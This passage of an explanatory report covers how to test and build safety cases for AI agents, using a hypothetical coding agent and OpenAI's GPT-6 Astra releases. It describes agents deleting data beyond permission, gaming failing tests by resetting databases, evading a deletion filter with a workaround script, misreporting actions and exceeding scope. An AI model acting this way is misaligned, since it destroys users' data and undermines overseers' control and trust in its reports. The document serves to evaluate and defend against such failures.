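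The company also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives this from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the odds that the agent is unsafe must fall to 1 to 100 before release. Starting from even odds between failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a tester would need 92,097 runs without a failure to favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. For rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million, the same formula gives about 9.2 million runs.

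A stopping rule states how many tasks each test will include, what would end it early, and what the company will do after each possible result. The company plans to use an amplified test and expects the estimate to be right within a factor of three, so it could adopt this rule:

| Amplified estimate, per million tasks | True rate, if the estimate is right within a factor of three | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
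| 0.33 or less | At most 1 | Target met, subject to other checks |
| Between 0.33 and 3 | Could be above or below 1 | Target not shown |
| More than 3 | Above 1 | Target missed |

The middle row will cause the most argument. If the company hasn't agreed in advance that "not shown" means no release without a further remedy, a manager with a deadline will be tempted to read it as "nearly met". Stelling and colleagues similarly want developers to commit in advance to a required level of safeguards for each level of risk, and to pause if they cannot reach it.

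### Matching each claim to a test

The company first gives the agent 3,000 ordinary tasks, and it deletes nothing without permission. By the rule of three, the true rate of unauthorized deletions could still be as high as 1,000 per million tasks, a thousand times the target. An agent that deleted data 100 times per million tasks would pass this test about three times out of four. The result is useful evidence that the agent does not delete data very often on tasks like these, but it is far from enough to show that the agent meets the target.

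To demonstrate the target by direct counting, the agent would have to complete 3 million tasks without a failure. At half an hour per task, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in about two months. The company might be able to afford that once, but it would have to restart the count after any change to the agent.

The amplified test gives an estimated rate of 2 per million. For short pieces of code, such estimates have mostly been within a factor of three of direct counts, but an agent that takes up to 200 actions is a harder case. If the factor of three holds here, the true rate is between about 0.7 and 6 per million. The target of 1 per million lies inside that range, so the company has not shown that the agent meets it. Because the best estimate is twice the target, the test suggests the agent is more likely to miss the target than meet it.

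The company also runs the agent under harsher conditions to find out what makes it delete data. In one test, the company almost fills the disk, and the agent deletes backups to make room in 30 of 100 tasks. The engineers now know that the agent can fail in this way and where to look. They can't tell from this test how often customers will lose data, because that depends on how often disks fill up.

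### Diagnosing the failures and choosing a remedy

Engineers read the record of every deletion in the amplified test and sort the deletions by cause. After they convert the rate for each cause to its rate in normal use, two causes remain. The agent resets a database to make a failing test pass, which accounts for 1.7 of the 2 deletions per million. It also removes folders it mistakes for its own, which accounts for the other 0.3.

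The company could fix the main cause by training the agent never to reset a database it did not create. If that worked completely, the estimate would fall to 0.3 per million, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, just inside the target. But the retrained agent might have a new fault, so the company would have to repeat the tests on tasks it had kept out of training.

Narrowing the envelope to exclude database work would give much the same figures without retraining. The company would have to enforce the restriction by withholding database passwords from the agent, since some staff will ignore or forget an instruction in the user guide. The company would also lose the agent's help with those tasks.

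The third option is a filter that blocks any command to delete data the agent did not create until a person approves it. The altered agent attempts many such deletions, so it can be used to test the filter too. Suppose that 10 of 200 attempts get through. With 95 percent confidence, the filter misses no more than about 8.5 percent of attempts like these. If the agent attempts 6 deletions per million tasks, the top of the range, no more than about 0.5 per million would succeed.

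This test could easily make the filter look more effective than it is. When the filter blocks a command, a persistent agent may write a short program that deletes the same files. Testers should therefore let the agent continue after each block and count the tasks that end with data missing. The filter might also be worse at catching a kind of deletion that the altered agent rarely attempts.

If no remedy brings the whole range below the target, the company should not deploy the agent. The company's own rule requires evidence that the agent is safe enough, so the company doesn't have to prove that the agent is dangerous. In this example, staff need the agent for database work, so the company chooses the filter and leaves the agent unchanged.

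### Accepting a failure seen only above the envelope

The company still has to deal with the agent that deletes backups when the disk is almost full. The written envelope requires at least 20 gigabytes of free space, and the agent never deleted a backup in 3,000 tasks that met this requirement. An engineer might propose accepting the failure because it happens only outside the envelope.

That reason is incomplete, because systems in service sometimes leave their envelopes. The failure's contribution to the overall rate is the chance of leaving the envelope multiplied by the chance of failing once outside it. If the disk fills up in 1 of every 100,000 tasks and the agent then deletes backups 30 percent of the time, the result is 3 deletions per million tasks, three times the target. If an automatic check stops the agent when space runs low, and the check itself fails once in 100 times, the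 contribution falls to 0.03 per million, which the company can reasonably accept.

Anyone who wants to accept a failure seen beyond the operating envelope should explain its mechanism and why it needs the extreme condition. They should also test close to the limit, for example with 25, 20 and 15 gigabytes free, since the failure may start under less extreme conditions than the first test suggested. The limit should be enforced by something the agent cannot alter, and they should estimate how often that enforcement will fail. A named person should then accept the remaining risk, and the failure should stay in the record. Aviation regulators accept that every wing will break at some load, but the manufacturer has shown how far that load is from any expected in service, and pilots must stay within set limits.

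A company cannot prevent some conditions by excluding them from the operating envelope. An agent that reads code from outside the company may encounter a file containing a hostile instruction, even if the envelope excludes hostile files. If the agent deletes data as a result, the company should treat this as a failure in normal use. It should be equally cautious where one failure would be catastrophic, because a small error in estimating how often the limit fails could matter a great deal.

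### Limited release as a check on the estimate

With the filter in place, the company releases the agent to a fifth of its staff for 50,000 tasks, which takes about five months. It records every attempted deletion, including those the filter blocks, so it can check the estimate of 2 per million without waiting for anyone to lose data.

If there are no attempts, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 60 per million, 30 times the estimate. The table shows how likely a result of no attempts would be at different true rates.

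| True rate of attempts, per million tasks | Expected attempts in 50,000 tasks | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the estimate) | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 6 | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 20 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 60 | 3 | 5 percent |
| 200 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

The release would almost certainly reveal an amplified estimate that was too low by a factor of 100, but it would probably show no failures if the estimate were too low by a factor of three. A release without failures therefore cannot confirm that the system meets the target. Extending the release to a year at full volume, or 600,000 tasks, would lower the bound only to 5 per million.

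If the estimate is right, the chance of one attempt is about 10 percent, so one would be mildly surprising. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5 percent, so if that happens, the company should assume that the estimate is too low or that real tasks differ from the test tasks. It should write down its response to each outcome beforehand, and halt the release if any deletion gets past the filter.

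A limited release exposes real users to the risk, so it is a poor substitute for the earlier tests. The company can justify one here because the filter test already supports the target and because it can keep copies of everything the agent can delete. Neither would be true of a system whose failures are irreversible. The company must also allow time for people to notice failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release that started with a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days can reveal frequent or conspicuous failures, but a deleted archive may go unnoticed for months.

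### Putting the results into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. It counts release to certain users, or use for certain tasks, as a type of deployment, so the coding agent needs one safety case for the limited release and another for general use.

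Lee and colleagues describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the set of facts offered for it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The case for general use of the coding agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts at most 6 unauthorised deletions per million tasks | Amplified estimate of 2 per million | Similar estimates were usually right within a factor of three | The agent's tasks are longer than those used to check the method |
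| The filter misses at most 8.5 percent of attempts | 10 of 200 attempts got through | The altered agent's attempts resemble the normal agent's | A kind of deletion may be absent from the test |
| Full disks add at most 0.03 deletions per million | 30 deletions in 100 tasks, disk records and tests of the automatic check | The chances of each step multiply | The check may fail more often on a busy machine |
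| The estimate is not too low by more than a factor of 30 | No attempts in 50,000 tasks | Staff in the limited release assign typical tasks | Volunteers may choose easier tasks |

Together, the first three rows allow about 0.54 deletions per million tasks, which is within the target. This total is rough because the first figure is a judgement about a method and the second is a statistical bound. The filter might also do worst on the deletions the agent attempts most often, and multiplying the two rates would then give too low a figure.

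Tests beyond the envelope depend heavily on the third column. Kaur points out that a clean result on test inputs puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links those inputs to the ones the system receives in deployment. A test report can leave that link unstated, but in a safety case the company has to write it down, which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on one or more of three arguments: the model is unable to do the harm, the safeguards prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Testing the model with safeguards removed helps a developer choose among them. If the model fails at a dangerous task without them, the developer can argue inability. If it succeeds, the developer has to rely on the other two arguments and test them separately. The coding agent can delete data,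 so its safety case depends on the filter and on how rarely the agent tries to do so.

Developers sometimes argue instead that a system is no worse than what it replaces. If a company's programmers accidentally delete data five times per million tasks, an agent that does so twice per million looks like an improvement, but it still misses a target of once per million. Lee and colleagues caution that the baseline may never have been formally certified. Stelling and colleagues add that when companies measure their risk against competitors, standards can slip across the industry.

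Lee and colleagues note that a traditional safety case also assumes the approved design will stay the same until the next formal change. Because suppliers update AI models, the case should state which version was tested. If that version changes, the case should lapse until someone has checked which evidence still applies.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

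The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines for developers, several of which concern tests beyond normal conditions. Under these guidelines, developers should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model saved during training, and close the gaps they find. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking the run. They should also store the agents' records in a form nobody can edit later.

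IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI proposal for several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case. Any one of them could veto the training run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

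The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, so they do not specify when a product is ready. But the vetoes and the automatic pause would work equally well for a release. A veto is more credible when the person holding it gains nothing from a launch, but all the reviewers in these reports work for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies they assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

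OpenAI extended some of these ideas to deployment. For Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

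OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared standards under which companies would show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

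### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas.

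Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also better at finishing tasks without stopping early, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. The two goals can conflict because an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also act without permission. A test that measured only completed tasks would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like the better product.

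The press accounts give no failure rates, numbers of runs or pass marks for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did publish a failure rate for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. A reader needs the number of runs to interpret the zero. GPT-6 Astra also carried out attacks in AISI's simulated supply-chain scenarios, which shows that a clean result in one set of scenarios can reveal little about another.

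OpenAI broadly followed the order described here when it compared test results with a standard, declined to release the model, and planned to investigate the cause. Outsiders cannot tell whether it set the standard before seeing the results or judged afterwards that they were bad enough. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality may both have influenced the decision, and they are hard to separate for an agent that misreports its own work. The same post quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, and that OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base.

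In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the regression, a reviewer would want all three Astra models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

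### What a reviewer should find in the report

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one measure of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur proposes a template that would make such omissions obvious. The list below adapts the template to tests beyond the envelope and fills it in for the coding agent.

| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
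|---|---|
| Claim, target and date set | At most one unauthorised deletion per million tasks, agreed before the first run |
| System tested | Model version, tools and permissions, and whether the filter was on in each test |
| Envelope and stress | At least 20 gigabytes free in normal use, and almost none in the disk test |
| Counting rules | A task counts once, with blocked and successful deletions recorded separately |
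| Exact counts | 0 of 3,000 ordinary tasks, 30 of 100 with a full disk, 10 of 200 attempts missed by the filter, 0 of 50,000 in limited release |
| Repeated runs | How many runs shared a task or an environment, and how the bounds allow for it |
| Check on detection | How many deliberately planted deletions the recording system caught |
| Conversion to normal use | An estimate of 2 per million, a range of 0.7 to 6, and the reason for assuming a factor of three |
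| Diagnosis | The cause of every kind of deletion, and whether it can occur inside the envelope |
| Warning signs | Which ones the testers looked for, and what they found |
| Accepted failures | Deletion of backups on a full disk, with the justification and the name of the person who accepted it |
| Abandoned tests | Every test that the company stopped, repeated or left out of the estimate, with the reason |
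| Decision | Release with the filter on, the people who could have vetoed it, and any who objected |
| Reasons to reopen it | A new model version, a second attempted deletion, or any deletion that gets past the filter |

If no practical number of clean runs could show that a system meets a target, Kaur would have the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on. In the coding agent's report, the developer would write that the 3,000 ordinary tasks and the limited release do not establish that the agent meets the target, and that the claim relies on the amplified estimate and the test of the filter.
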